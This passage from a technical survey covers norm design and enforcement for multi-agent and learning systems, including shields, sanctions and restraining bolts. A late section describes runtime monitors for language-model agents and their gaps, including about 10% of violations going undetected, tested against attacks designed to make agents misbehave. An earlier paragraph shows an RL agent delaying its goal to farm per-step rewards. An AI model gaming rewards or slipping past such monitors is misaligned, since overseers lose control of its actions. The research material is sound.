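In words, there are strategies x and y such that if agent 1 could achieve its goal by switching from x to another strategy, x already achieves it, and the same holds for agent 2 and y.

This expressiveness makes model checking computationally hard. For full strategy logic, the problem is non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time as formulae grow. The formula above is far from the worst case because it switches only once from "there is" to "for all". Deciding whether an equilibrium exists when agents have LTL goals takes doubly exponential time.

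Probabilities make the problem even harder. *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)* (Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám, 2025) defines a logic that can compare the probabilities of several independent executions, and so can express that a Nash equilibrium exists in a turn-based game with chance events. Model checking for this logic is undecidable in general, but becomes decidable if strategies have bounded memory. It takes at most exponential time if strategies have no memory and do not randomise.

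### A norm that benefits both agents but is not stable

Compliance is not always an equilibrium in the earlier example, where there are two agents and one resource, and the holder can keep it or pass it on at each step. Ågotnes and colleagues give each agent i a ranked list of CTL goals and use pᵢ to mean that i has the resource.

| Rank | Goal | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ⊤ | no demand at all |
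| 1 | EF pᵢ | i may get the resource at some point |
| 2 | EG EF pᵢ | on some run, i can always still get it later |
| 3 | EF EG pᵢ | i may get it and then have it for good |
| 4 | AG EF pᵢ | whatever happens, i can still get it later |
| 5 | EF AG pᵢ | i may reach a point from which it is certain to have it for good |
| 6 | AG AF pᵢ | i is certain to get it again and again |
| 7 | AG(AF pᵢ ∧ EF EG pᵢ) | as 6, and i may always end up with it for good |
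| 8 | AG pᵢ | i always has it |

(The published formula for rank 7 has EG pᵢ in place of EF EG pᵢ. That would make it equivalent to rank 8, and the published payoffs fit only the version in the table.)

An agent's utility is the highest rank whose goal holds no matter which agent starts with the resource. Without a norm, both agents have a utility of 4, because it is always possible for each to get the resource later but not guaranteed, since the other may never give it up.

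Now consider a norm that whoever has the resource must pass it on at the next step. If both comply, they alternate and each reaches rank 6, a benefit of 2. If only agent 1 complies, agent 2 always gets the resource back and may then keep it, so agent 2 reaches rank 7, a benefit of 3. Agent 1 stays at rank 4, because agent 2 may still hold on to the resource forever. The benefits, with agent 1's first, are:

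| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 does not** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Mutual compliance is the only outcome in which both agents benefit, but it is not an equilibrium, because either agent can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by breaking the norm. The other three outcomes are all equilibria. When only one agent complies, it would still get 0 if it stopped, and the other would drop from 3 to 2 if it started. When neither complies, an agent that starts to comply alone still gets 0.

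The agents in this model decide whether to comply only once, before the system starts. They cannot retaliate the way the conditional contributors did, so the result does not rule out stable sharing between agents that can respond to each other.

Stability is also a poor guide to whether a norm is good. The example has eight possible norms, one for each way of requiring one or both agents to pass the resource on or keep it. The ranks in the next table come from Ågotnes and colleagues' list, and the last column follows from comparing those ranks. Swapping the agents gives the three norms that the table leaves out.

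| Agent 1 must | Agent 2 must | Ranks if both comply | Is compliance an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass it on | pass it on | 6, 6 | no |
| pass it on | (no rule) | 4, 7 | yes |
| keep it | (no rule) | 5, 0 | yes |
| pass it on | keep it | 0, 8 | yes |
| keep it | keep it | 0, 0 | yes |

Seven of the eight norms are stable, including one that leaves both agents worse off than having no norm. That norm requires both agents to keep the resource, and an agent that breaks it alone only becomes free to give the resource away, which does not advance its own goals. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore use a separate criterion, individual rationality, which requires every agent to be better off under the norm than without it. Here, only the alternating norm meets that criterion, and it is the only unstable norm.

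Checking whether compliance with a given norm is an equilibrium takes polynomial time. Deciding whether a system has any non-empty norm with this property is NP-complete, even for two agents.

### Laws that leave a choice

Tennenholtz studied stability among cautious agents, which judge each strategy by its worst possible result. He found that a law can be stable because it does not tell the agents exactly what to do.

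In his example, two agents choose among four investments, A, B, C and D. A and B each earn 1 if the other agent also picks A or B. C earns 2 against B but 0 against A, and D earns 2 against A but 0 against B. If the law assigns A to agent 1, agent 2 can safely switch to D and earn 2. If the law assigns B to agent 1, agent 2 can switch to C. But if the law only bans C and D, agent 2 does not know whether it faces A or B. C or D could then earn 0, while A and B are certain to earn 1, so a cautious agent obeys.

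The argument depends heavily on the agents' caution, because an agent that maximises its average payoff would switch to D as soon as it thought A slightly more likely than B. Tennenholtz also shows that some games have no stable law, and that finding one is NP-complete in general. The problem becomes tractable when one agent has very few strategies compared with the other.

### Norms that survive breaches

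A Nash equilibrium does not protect against agents that break a norm by accident, out of malice or in groups. In their work on robustness, Ågotnes and colleagues ask how many agents can ignore a norm, for whatever reason, before it stops achieving its objective.

In one example, four conference delegates share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Delegate a needs the printer and a PC, b the printer and a scanner, c a scanner and a PC, and d only a scanner. The norm requires delegates who have everything they need to release it all at their next turn, and the objective is for each delegate to repeatedly have everything they need at once.

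Both a and b have to comply, because either could hold on to the only printer. At least one of c and d must comply too, since otherwise they could hold both scanners and leave b without one. The norm's resilience, the number of arbitrary defectors it can tolerate, is therefore 0. If a goes home, it is enough for any two of the remaining three to comply, and the resilience rises to 1. If instead all four stay but each needs only a PC, the resilience is 2, because two defectors can take two PCs and the others can share the third.

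Resilience thus depends on the supply of resources as well as on the norm, and a designer could raise it by buying a second printer. Computing resilience is hard in general (the underlying decision problems are co-NP-complete). But checking whether a particular group's compliance is enough is easy when the objective concerns only what happens on every run, because further compliance then cannot make the objective fail.

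### Choosing sanctions

If no norm is both beneficial and stable, the designer can change the payoffs. Bulling and Dastani's *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design* represents a norm by two kinds of rule. A "counts-as" rule classifies certain states as violations, such as those in which a driver has parked without paying. A sanction rule attaches a consequence to the violation, such as a fine of 50 euros.

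Each agent has an ordered list of LTL formulae, each with a number, and its payoff is the number for the first formula that is true of the run. The designer specifies a desired formula for each combination of preferences the agents might have. A set of norms and sanctions succeeds if, for every combination, the desired formula is true in every Nash equilibrium of the modified system.

A fine can stabilise the sharing of the resource. For the moment, treat the benefits in the earlier table as amounts of money, and suppose that an agent that rejects the norm always pays a fine of 2:

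| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent 1 does not** | 1, 0 | −2, −2 |

Compliance is now better for each agent whatever the other does, so mutual compliance is the only equilibrium. Any fine above 1 has this effect. With a fine of exactly 1, mutual compliance is an equilibrium, but so are the two outcomes in which only one agent complies, and Bulling and Dastani's criterion is not met. With a smaller fine, mutual compliance is still not an equilibrium. If the authorities catch only one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 4, because the agents compare the gain of 1 with the average fine. Ågotnes and colleagues note that breaches can be hard to detect and that penalties can be hard to impose across national borders.

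However, the benefits are differences between ranks, not amounts of money, and subtracting 2 from a rank has no meaning. The designer needs a penalty so unwelcome that each agent would rather share the resource without a penalty than have the chance to keep it with one. To work out how large that penalty must be, the designer has to know more about the agents' preferences than their ranks.

An example from Bulling and Dastani shows how powerful their sanctions are. Two agents each show heads or tails. If they differ, the propositions m₁ and m₂ both become true, which the designer wants to prevent. With one set of preferences, both agents want a mismatch, and the only equilibria are mismatches. The sanction makes m₁ false whenever both propositions are true. This removes the state that a mismatch would lead to from the modified model, so the agents cannot show different sides, and the sanction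 works more like a ban than a fine. Bulling and Dastani acknowledge that sanctions able to change any fact can steer agents almost arbitrarily, and they suggest limiting which facts a sanction may change.

Finding suitable sanctions is harder than finding a useful social law. The designer needs a set of norms such that, for every combination of strategies, either the desired formula is true or some agent has a profitable deviation. This condition has three alternating quantifiers ("there is", "for every", "there is"), which puts the problem at the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, two levels above NP. Checking a given set of norms is at the second level. Bulling and Dastani (2016), in *Norm-based mechanism design*, report the same two levels for a more developed version of the framework.

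### Rational verification

A designer may also leave the payoffs alone and work out what the agents' own goals will lead them to do. Rational verification, developed by Michael Wooldridge, Julian Gutierrez and others, is the equilibrium counterpart of model checking. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez et al., 2022) defines the problem as checking whether a temporal formula is true of the runs that could arise if the agents chose strategies that form an equilibrium. The formula needs to hold in only one equilibrium if the designer can recommend that equilibrium to the agents, but in all of them if the designer has no influence over their choice.

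Suppose that both robots in the four-state passage start outside, and that each most prefers to enter at some point without ever colliding, next prefers to stay outside, and least prefers to collide. Ordinary model checking rejects the exclusion rule because the robots are able to collide. But the rule holds in every equilibrium, because either robot in a collision could have done better by staying outside forever.

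"Robot 1 eventually enters" is true in equilibria where the robots take turns, but not in every equilibrium. Robot 2 could enter at the first step and stay there while robot 1 remains outside. This is also an equilibrium, because robot 1 could enter only by causing a collision.

The result depends on how the modeller writes the goals. Suppose each robot has a single goal, to enter without a collision, and counts every other outcome as equally bad. Then both robots rushing in and staying there is an equilibrium, because neither can achieve its goal by changing its strategy alone. The exclusion rule fails in this equilibrium even though both robots want to avoid collisions. This matters in practice because the tool EVE, which *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) describes, takes each agent's goal as an LTL formula. EVE can check whether a formula holds in some or every equilibrium,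 and can construct strategies for the agents.

Another problem is that a claim about every equilibrium is trivially true in a system that has none. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, calls this the "temptation of chaos". He considers subgame-perfect equilibria, in which the strategies must still form an equilibrium after any possible history, so agents cannot rely on threats they would not carry out. (The conditional contributors pass this test, because once somebody has kept their coins, keeping is each agent's best reply to the other.) In one of his games, a player who always receives 0 still satisfies the requirement "more than 1 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium", because the game has no such equilibrium. Bulling and Dastani's criterion has the same problem, since their agents cannot randomise and a set of sanctions could therefore pass by leaving them with no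 equilibrium.

To fix this, Brice considers the responses that are as close to rational as possible. An ε-equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its own. Brice takes the smallest ε for which an ε-equilibrium exists and checks that the requirement holds in every ε-equilibrium for that ε. In his example that ε is 1, and the player who always receives 0 now fails, as it intuitively should. The problem does not arise in games of fixed length with chance events, because these always have equilibria (*Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, 2025).

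### Learning an equilibrium with temporal goals

All these methods need a model of the system, but in 2021 Lewis Hammond and colleagues published a method that lets several agents learn to satisfy temporal-logic formulae in an unknown environment. It maximises a sum of satisfaction probabilities, which suits agents that cooperate, but an agent might still do better by changing its own strategy.

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) adds equilibrium as a constraint. Each agent has a formula about finite runs and a threshold, such as "reach the target without a collision, with probability at least 0.1". Its payoff is the probability that its formula is true. The task is to find strategies that meet a given agent's threshold and form an ε-equilibrium, with ε set at 0.05.

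The method translates each formula into a small automaton that tracks progress through an episode. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the end if the formula is true and 0 otherwise, so its average reward equals the probability of success. Standard learning algorithms then train all the agents together.

Since runs cannot establish an equilibrium, Adalat and colleagues test for one by looking for deviations. They freeze all but one agent's policy, train that agent further to see how much it can gain, and repeat this for each agent. A large gain shows that the policies are unstable. A small gain is weaker evidence that they are stable, because longer training might have found a better deviation.

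They tried the method on eight games and reported results for the most successful agent in each. In a 20-round Stag Hunt, that agent's formula required the two to settle into hunting the stag together. The formula was true in every test episode, and the search found no profitable deviation. In a game about harvesting apples, the agent succeeded in 82% of episodes, just above its threshold of 80%, but the search found deviations worth a total of 0.21 to the agents. An agent can therefore meet its threshold without the outcome being stable, which an evaluation that reported only the success rate would miss. Nash-Q, the one algorithm they prove converges under certain conditions, finished within 96 hours only in the Stag Hunt.

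Some requirements can't be met in equilibrium, however long the agents train. In one pursuit game, a guard had to catch an intruder with probability at least 0.3. Adalat and colleagues calculated that the intruder could keep that probability to about 0.13 whatever the guard did. In any 0.05-equilibrium, the guard can therefore succeed with probability at most about 0.18, because otherwise the intruder would gain more than 0.05 by switching to the strategy that guarantees 0.13. The designer has to lower the threshold, change the game or give up the equilibrium condition.

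### If enforcement stopped

A designer can test whether agents would keep to a constraint without enforcement by removing all external fines and blocks from the model and checking whether any agent could gain by departing alone from the prescribed strategies. Hunting the stag together passes this test, as does keeping to the right when everyone else does. Unconditional contributions to the public goods game with f = 1.5 fail. Sharing the resource under a fine also fails, because without the fine an agent can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by breaking the norm. Conditional contributions pass if the game goes on for long enough, because the agents do the punishing themselves.

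A rule that fails the equilibrium condition may still be worth having, but the designer has to keep enforcing it for as long as it is needed. Even when a rule passes, the agents may need help at the start to avoid settling on a different equilibrium, such as the one in the stag hunt where both take hares.

With learning agents, the designer can also run the test as an experiment, by switching off enforcement and watching what they do. The agents must keep learning during the experiment, since fixed policies may simply repeat the behaviour learned in training. The agents also need time to explore, because one that has never been able to keep its coins has no experience of what keeping them would earn, and may go on contributing for a while only for that reason.

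## How a constraint is made to bind on learning agents

In the public goods game with f = 1.5, an agent gains 0.5 by keeping its two coins, whatever its partner does. A designer who wants both agents to contribute can change this in three ways:

- Regimentation makes a violation impossible. The designer removes the option of keeping the coins.
- A sanction leaves the option open but attaches a cost to it. Any fine above 0.5 makes contributing the better choice.
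- A change of learning objective alters what the agents learn to maximise. If the designer trains each agent on the sum of both payoffs, contributing is worth 6 instead of 5 when the partner contributes, and 5 instead of 4 when the partner does not.

For a learning agent, sanctions and objectives overlap, because a fine during training also changes the reward. After training, a fine that remains in the environment can still deter an agent that keeps learning or planning ahead, whereas a penalty that was only in the training reward has no effect beyond how it already shaped the policy.

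Regimentation suits hard requirements, where a single breach is unacceptable and the designer can predict what each action may lead to. It suits norms less well, because duties that arise from a violation, such as apologising for a broken promise, never apply, and an agent with two conflicting duties may have no permitted action left. Sanctions and objectives leave every action available, so an agent can break the less important of two norms and then make up for it. But they do not guarantee that any particular run will be free of violations.

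### Building a shield

A shield is a form of regimentation for learning agents. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) showed how to construct one automatically from a temporal-logic formula and a model of the environment.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a line that it must never cross. Its state is its distance from the line in metres and its speed, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres per step. At each step the robot speeds up by 1, slows down by 1 or keeps its speed, then moves at the new speed. The construction has four stages.

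1. **Turn the formula into an automaton.** For G ¬crossed, the automaton has two states, "fine" and "violated", and cannot leave the second. A rule with a deadline needs extra states to count the steps.
2. **Combine the automaton with the model.** The model has to cover only what matters to the formula, so it can leave out the robot's rewards. Each combined state here consists of a distance, a speed and the state of the automaton.
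3. **Solve a game between the agent and the environment.** As in the earlier *Shield Synthesis* (2015), the agent wins if the game never leaves the safe states. An algorithm starts with all of these and repeatedly deletes any state in which the agent has no action that is certain to keep it among the rest. The first pass deletes three states: speed 2 at the line, speed 3 at the line and speed 3 one metre away. In each of them, the robot will cross even if it brakes. The second pass deletes speed 3 at two metres, because braking would bring the robot to the line at speed 2. The third pass finds nothing more to delete.
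4. **Filter the actions.** The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to one of the remaining states.

Two metres from the line at speed 1, for example, the robot may brake or hold its speed but not speed up. If it sped up, it would not cross the line immediately, so a filter that checked only one step ahead would allow it. The robot would then be at the line with speed 2, unable to stop before crossing it.

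The shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. If it acts after, it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, and the agent learns from the safe action and its result. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022), the agent also learns from an invented record in which its unsafe choice led to the same result and earned a penalty. Other shields make risky actions less likely instead of blocking them, as the next section explains.

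Because the environment is an opponent in the game, the shield guards against everything the model allows, however unlikely. If the robot's brakes might fail at any step, the model has to allow for them failing at every step. The robot then has to stand still forever, since any movement could take it across the line.

The guarantee also depends on the model being accurate. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, once the environment does something the model rules out, every later state counts as safe, so the shield no longer guarantees anything. Melcer and colleagues report writing several versions of their models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones. Shielding also handles only safety properties, so a liveness rule needs a deadline before a shield can enforce it.

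### One shield for several agents

The simplest way to extend shielding to several agents is a central shield, which treats them as one player whose moves are joint actions. It can permit every joint action that keeps the group in the winning states, but it must receive every agent's intended action before any of them acts. It can also be very large. The shield that Melcer and colleagues generated for just two agents on a grid had 71,130 states before they removed duplicates and unreachable states.

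In 2021, Ingy Elsayed-Aly and colleagues proposed factored shields, which divide the state space into regions and give each region its own shield. Each shield is responsible only for the agents currently in its region. Four robots on a 10-by-10 grid have 100 million possible joint positions, but even when all four are in the same 5-by-5 quarter, they have only 390,625. Agents still have to communicate with their region's shield, and neighbouring shields have to coordinate when an agent crosses between regions.

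### Why local shields forbid more

If the agents cannot communicate while they act, each needs its own shield. Suppose both robots are outside the passage and each can enter or stay out. The only unacceptable outcome is for both to enter.

| Joint action | Central shield | Local shields that assume the worst | Local shields with priority for robot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay out | permitted | permitted | permitted |
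| Only robot 1 enters | permitted | blocked | permitted |
| Only robot 2 enters | permitted | blocked | blocked |
| Both enter | blocked | blocked | blocked |

A central shield can permit three of the four joint actions, blocking only the one in which both robots enter. Local shields cannot permit all three, because if each robot may enter, both may enter at once. At least one robot must therefore be barred from entering, which also rules out the harmless case where it enters alone. If each shield blocks any action that could be unsafe given some choice by the other robot, neither robot can enter. The best that local shields can do in a single step is to give one robot priority, as in the split of the exclusion rule into local constraints.

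Melcer and colleagues' algorithm derives local shields from a central one. In each state, it starts with one safe joint action and then tries adding actions for each agent in turn. It accepts an action only if every resulting joint action is safe and each agent can still work out the shield's next state from what it observes. The second condition matters because the shield's next state may depend on what the other agents did. For instance, an agent that cannot see whether another has opened a valve may not know which rules apply next.

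The tests used four grid maps where two agents had to swap places without colliding. Out of 25 joint actions, the central shield permitted 23.30 on average and the local shields 22.07. The local shields were stricter mainly when the agents were close together. Neither kind allowed any collisions in the tests, while agents without a shield had up to 12.3 violations per 100 episodes, depending on the map.

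The agents earned similar rewards under both kinds of shield in most of the tests. But with random starting positions, agents with local shields earned less than those with the central shield on two maps, 80.3 against 88.4 on one and 73.1 against 78.1 on the other. In a different task, where the agents had momentum but could not observe their speed, local shields led to higher rewards than the central one (82.8 against 70.9 from a fixed start). A stricter shield can thus reduce reward or make a task easier to learn.

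### Contracts between agents

Giving the same agent priority everywhere may rule out the joint action with the highest reward. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) let the agents' rewards influence which restrictions apply. A contract in their method consists of one safety formula for each agent, which serves as that agent's promise to the others. For example, if robot 2 promises to stay out of the passage, robot 1's shield can let robot 1 enter.

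The method certifies a contract if it meets two conditions:

- The promises together imply the specification for the whole group.
- From the starting state, each agent has a non-empty set of permitted actions such that every combination keeps all the promises and leads to a state where the same is true again.

Under the second condition, if every promise has held so far, no permitted joint action can break one at the next step. Checking all the agents together, one step at a time, avoids circular reasoning, even though each agent relies on promises that the others can keep only if it keeps its own.

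One test environment, Pressure Plate, has two doors, each of which stays open only while an agent stands on the matching plate. A third agent, the runner, has to get through both doors to a goal. The specification requires that, until the runner reaches the goal, it always has a way back through any door it has entered. An ordinary local shield has to allow for the others stepping off their plates, so it keeps the runner away from the doors. The contract requires the other two to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can go through.

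Before training, an algorithm generates candidate contracts and keeps those it can certify. It certified 22 of 12,001 candidates in an environment where a line of cars must keep a safe distance, and 390 of 4,097 in a foraging game. During training, the agents try each certified contract for a block of five or ten episodes. A selection rule then favours the contracts that have recently earned the team the most reward, while still testing others. The agents change contracts only between episodes, so the proof of safety applies to each episode separately.

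Adalat and colleagues compared the method with others in six environments, with three training runs of a million steps for each setting. In three environments, ordinary local shields could enforce the specification, and agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those shields and nearly as much as agents under central control. In the other three, including Pressure Plate, no ordinary local shield could enforce the specification. Adalat and colleagues chose the specifications, so these results show that the problem can arise but not how common it is.

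The method can provably achieve the highest reward compatible with safety, but only if one of the certified contracts permits the best policy, and the selection rule is not guaranteed to select that contract. The approach also makes the agents more dependent on each other. If another agent's shield malfunctions and the agent steps off its plate, the runner may be trapped, whereas a shield designed for the worst case would have kept the runner out.

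### Agents that see only part of the state

So far, each agent has been able to observe everything its shield needs. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, consider agents that see only their surroundings and cannot communicate. The designer writes a short program, with branches and loops, that lists which states may come next. A compiler turns it into a shield for each agent. The shield tracks every situation consistent with the agent's observations and permits only actions acceptable in all of them.

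Memory can make up for missing observations. In one example, two agents see nothing, so a shield that depended only on the current observation would have to permit the same actions at every step. Yang and Yoshida's program instead specifies three successive sets of positions that take both agents to their targets. Each local shield follows this sequence, so the actions it permits depend on the time step.

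Another experiment used agents that moved at random among their permitted actions on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles. A cautious program applied the same rule in every situation, allowing moves only to safe states. A branching program applied different rules depending on what the agents could observe.

| Agents | How far they see | Shield | Collision | Shield has no safe action to offer | All reach their targets |
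|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | none | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 cells | cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 cells | branching | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 1 cell | branching | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | nothing | branching | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | none | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2 cells | branching | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 cell | branching | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

Both programs eliminated collisions, but the cautious one did so largely by keeping the agents where they were. With the branching program, when three agents could see only one cell away, the shield had no action it could guarantee was safe in 41.4% of cases. The zero collision rate is less reassuring here, because the designer of a real system would still have to decide what the agents should do in those cases.

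Sometimes a designer has neither a model nor a specification. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) trains a neural network for each agent to predict which of its actions are safe, using records of past violations. The structure of the networks ensures that every agent always has at least one permitted action. The shields greatly reduced violations but could not guarantee that none would occur, since they first have to learn from mistakes. The method also assumes that every state has a safe joint action, which is not true for the robot that reaches the line at speed 2.

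### Supervisors and restraining bolts

Shields have no natural way to represent exceptions, or duties that arise from a breach. A normative supervisor handles both by applying deontic logic while the agent runs. It translates the current state and the norms into a logical theory, and a theorem prover works out which actions are forbidden. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a driver who must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. To apply this exception, the supervisor also needs the rule that turning right counts as proceeding.

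In its original form, the supervisor removes forbidden actions, much as a shield does. If no action complies with all the norms, it recommends the one that violates the least of the normative system. Neufeld's paper uses the same theorem prover during training to decide when to punish the agent, which makes the supervisor part of the learning objective rather than a form of regimentation.

Restraining bolts, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019, constrain a learning agent entirely through rewards. The designer writes formulae in LTLf, the version of LTL for finite runs, and the agent earns a bonus whenever it satisfies one.

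Rewarding an agent for each step on which a norm holds can go wrong when the norm is conditional. The rule "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" is true whenever there are no pedestrians. Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 for each step on which the rule is true and 10 for reaching its destination, which ends the episode. Without discounting, it earns more by driving around empty streets for an extra 20 steps than by arriving. According to Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), written by two of the researchers involved, in some cases an agent either delays like this or ignores the norms, whatever the size of the per-step reward.

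Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, solved this by punishing violations instead of rewarding compliance. Each formula now describes a violation. If Vᵢ is 1 when a step violates norm i and 0 otherwise, and rᵢ is the penalty for that norm, the agent's reward becomes

R′ = R − r₁V₁ − r₂V₂ − … − rₙVₙ.

An automaton tracks each formula and resets after a violation, so the agent incurs a new penalty for each further breach. This suits contrary-to-duty obligations, because Ann can incur one penalty for breaking her promise and another for not apologising afterwards. The two duties caused a contradiction in standard deontic logic, but here they carry separate penalties, so she still has a reason to apologise after breaking the promise.

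### Ranking norms that conflict

The designer still has to choose the penalties, which is the problem of choosing K from the first section. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan address it in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), where they treat each norm as an objective of its own. For each norm, the agent learns to estimate the expected discounted number of violations,

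E[Vᵢ(0) + γVᵢ(1) + γ²Vᵢ(2) + …],

where Vᵢ(t) is 1 if the agent violates norm i at step t.

They first consider norms that do not conflict, meaning that in every state at least one action is optimal for all the norms at once. They prove that a single policy then minimises this number for every norm. The guarantee applies to the optimal policy, which a learning algorithm may not find, and it allows violations that no policy can avoid. Because of the discounting, an agent that must break a norm once has an incentive to delay the violation. With γ = 0.9, a violation ten steps later counts 35% as much.

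If norms conflict, the designer ranks them in an Ordered Normative Restraining Bolt. The agent should first minimise violations of the highest norm. Among the policies that do this equally well, it should choose those that minimise violations of the second norm, and so on, with its ordinary rewards last. Such a policy always exists. An algorithm calculates the smallest penalties that make it optimal, so the designer needs to supply only the ranking.

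Neufeld and colleagues tested this with a merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. The first norm required the merchant to reach the market by sunset, and the second required it to stay out of dangerous areas. The way to the market led through one such area. Under the second norm alone, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. Under both norms, it crossed that area but avoided another, even though crossing the other would have led to more resources.

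The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The norm against entering dangerous areas ranks lower but has the larger penalty, because a penalty also has to outweigh whatever the merchant could gain from the breach. A designer who gave the more important norm the larger penalty could therefore get the wrong behaviour.

In another test, the merchant had to enter a dangerous area, where a norm required it to hand over its goods if attacked. It handed them over and then avoided the next dangerous area. The designer can also suspend a norm by setting its penalty to zero, without retraining the agent. However, calculating the penalties for two norms in this small world took about 2.5 hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

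In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) searched for penalties instead of calculating them. They trained neural networks to play Pac-Man with many different penalties and kept the penalties that gave the best results. Pac-Man can earn extra points by eating ghosts. One norm forbids this, but another, with higher priority, requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. An ideal player under both norms would therefore eat exactly one ghost per game. A third norm requires Pac-Man to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost. PPO and DQN in the table are standard learning algorithms.

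| Norms | Algorithm | Games without a ghost eaten in time | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 72.7% | 3.64 | 85.2% |
| Eat no ghosts | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89.2% |
| Eat no ghosts, but one by 100 points | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 81.7% |
| Eat no ghosts, but one by 100 points | DQN | 40.6% | 0.09 | 18.1% |
| The same, and stand still afterwards | PPO | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90.0% |

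PPO came close to the ideal, but DQN, with the same penalties, broke the more important norm in two games out of five and lost most of them. The ranking of the norms was the same in both cases, so enforcement through rewards depends heavily on how well the agent learns. When the agents learned from images of the game, they followed the simpler norms but not the conflicting ones.

The 2026 paper also argues that strict ranking can be a mistake. If a self-driving car's highest norm is to avoid collisions, and every trip carries a tiny risk of one, the car will never leave the garage. The search therefore scores each policy by

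(average reward ÷ highest possible reward) + Σᵢ b^w(i) × (share of possible violations of norm i avoided),

where w(i) is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. A very large b reproduces the strict ranking. With a smaller b, a big improvement on a minor norm can justify a slightly worse record on a major one. In one set of Pac-Man norms, raising b brought only marginal gains on the higher norm and many more violations of the lower. The designer now has to decide how much of one norm is worth giving up for another, which the strict ranking had avoided.

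### Rules for language-model agents

Agents built on language models usually act by calling tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so a designer can check each call before it takes effect, without retraining the model. These checks are difficult because the rules often exist only as ordinary text, as do many of the actions they apply to.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to run a command, a rule might check whether the command deletes files and, if so, ask the user for permission. With handwritten rules, the system prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that run code and all hazardous actions by agents in simulated physical environments. It also made self-driving vehicles comply fully with the traffic laws tested. The checks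 took milliseconds.

Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a language model, were less reliable. For agents in physical environments, 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. The rules prevented self-driving vehicles from breaking the law in five of eight scenarios.

ShieldAgent, by Chen, Kang and Li (2025), uses a language model to extract rules that a program can check from existing policy documents and to group them by the actions they concern. When the protected agent acts, the system retrieves the relevant rules and checks the agent's behaviour against them. The test set contains about 3,000 pairs of instructions and action sequences from six web environments, collected with attacks designed to make agents misbehave. ShieldAgent detected 90.1% of the violations and averaged 11.3% better accuracy than earlier methods across this and three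 other test sets.

At that rate, about one violation in ten goes undetected, which is too many for a hard requirement. Unlike the shield for the robot at the line, neither system solves a game against a model of the environment. An agent could therefore take a series of permitted steps and reach a state where every available action breaks a rule.

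## Checking behaviour with a probabilistic logic program

Suppose an agent must hunt the stag whenever its partner is ready, and camera data gives an 80% chance that the partner is ready. A shield that only permits or blocks actions has to round this up to "ready". A probabilistic logic program keeps the estimate and combines logical rules with uncertain facts to compute the probability that an action or a policy satisfies a specification.

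### Facts, rules and possible worlds

Luc De Raedt, Angelika Kimmig and Hannu Toivonen introduced ProbLog, a language for such programs, in 2007. Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013), in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*, explain it with a house alarm. A shortened version of their program is:

```
0.1::burglary.
0.2::earthquake.
alarm :- burglary.
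alarm :- earthquake.
```

The first two lines are probabilistic facts. There is a burglary with probability 0.1 and, independently, an earthquake with probability 0.2. The other lines are rules, in which ":-" means "if". In longer rules a comma means "and", and "\\+" means "not".

A possible world assigns true or false to each probabilistic fact, and the rules then determine everything else. The world's probability is the product of the probabilities of those assignments.

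| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability of the world | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | yes |
| no | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | no |

The probability of a query is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. For "alarm" this is 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.28. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 would count the world with both causes twice.

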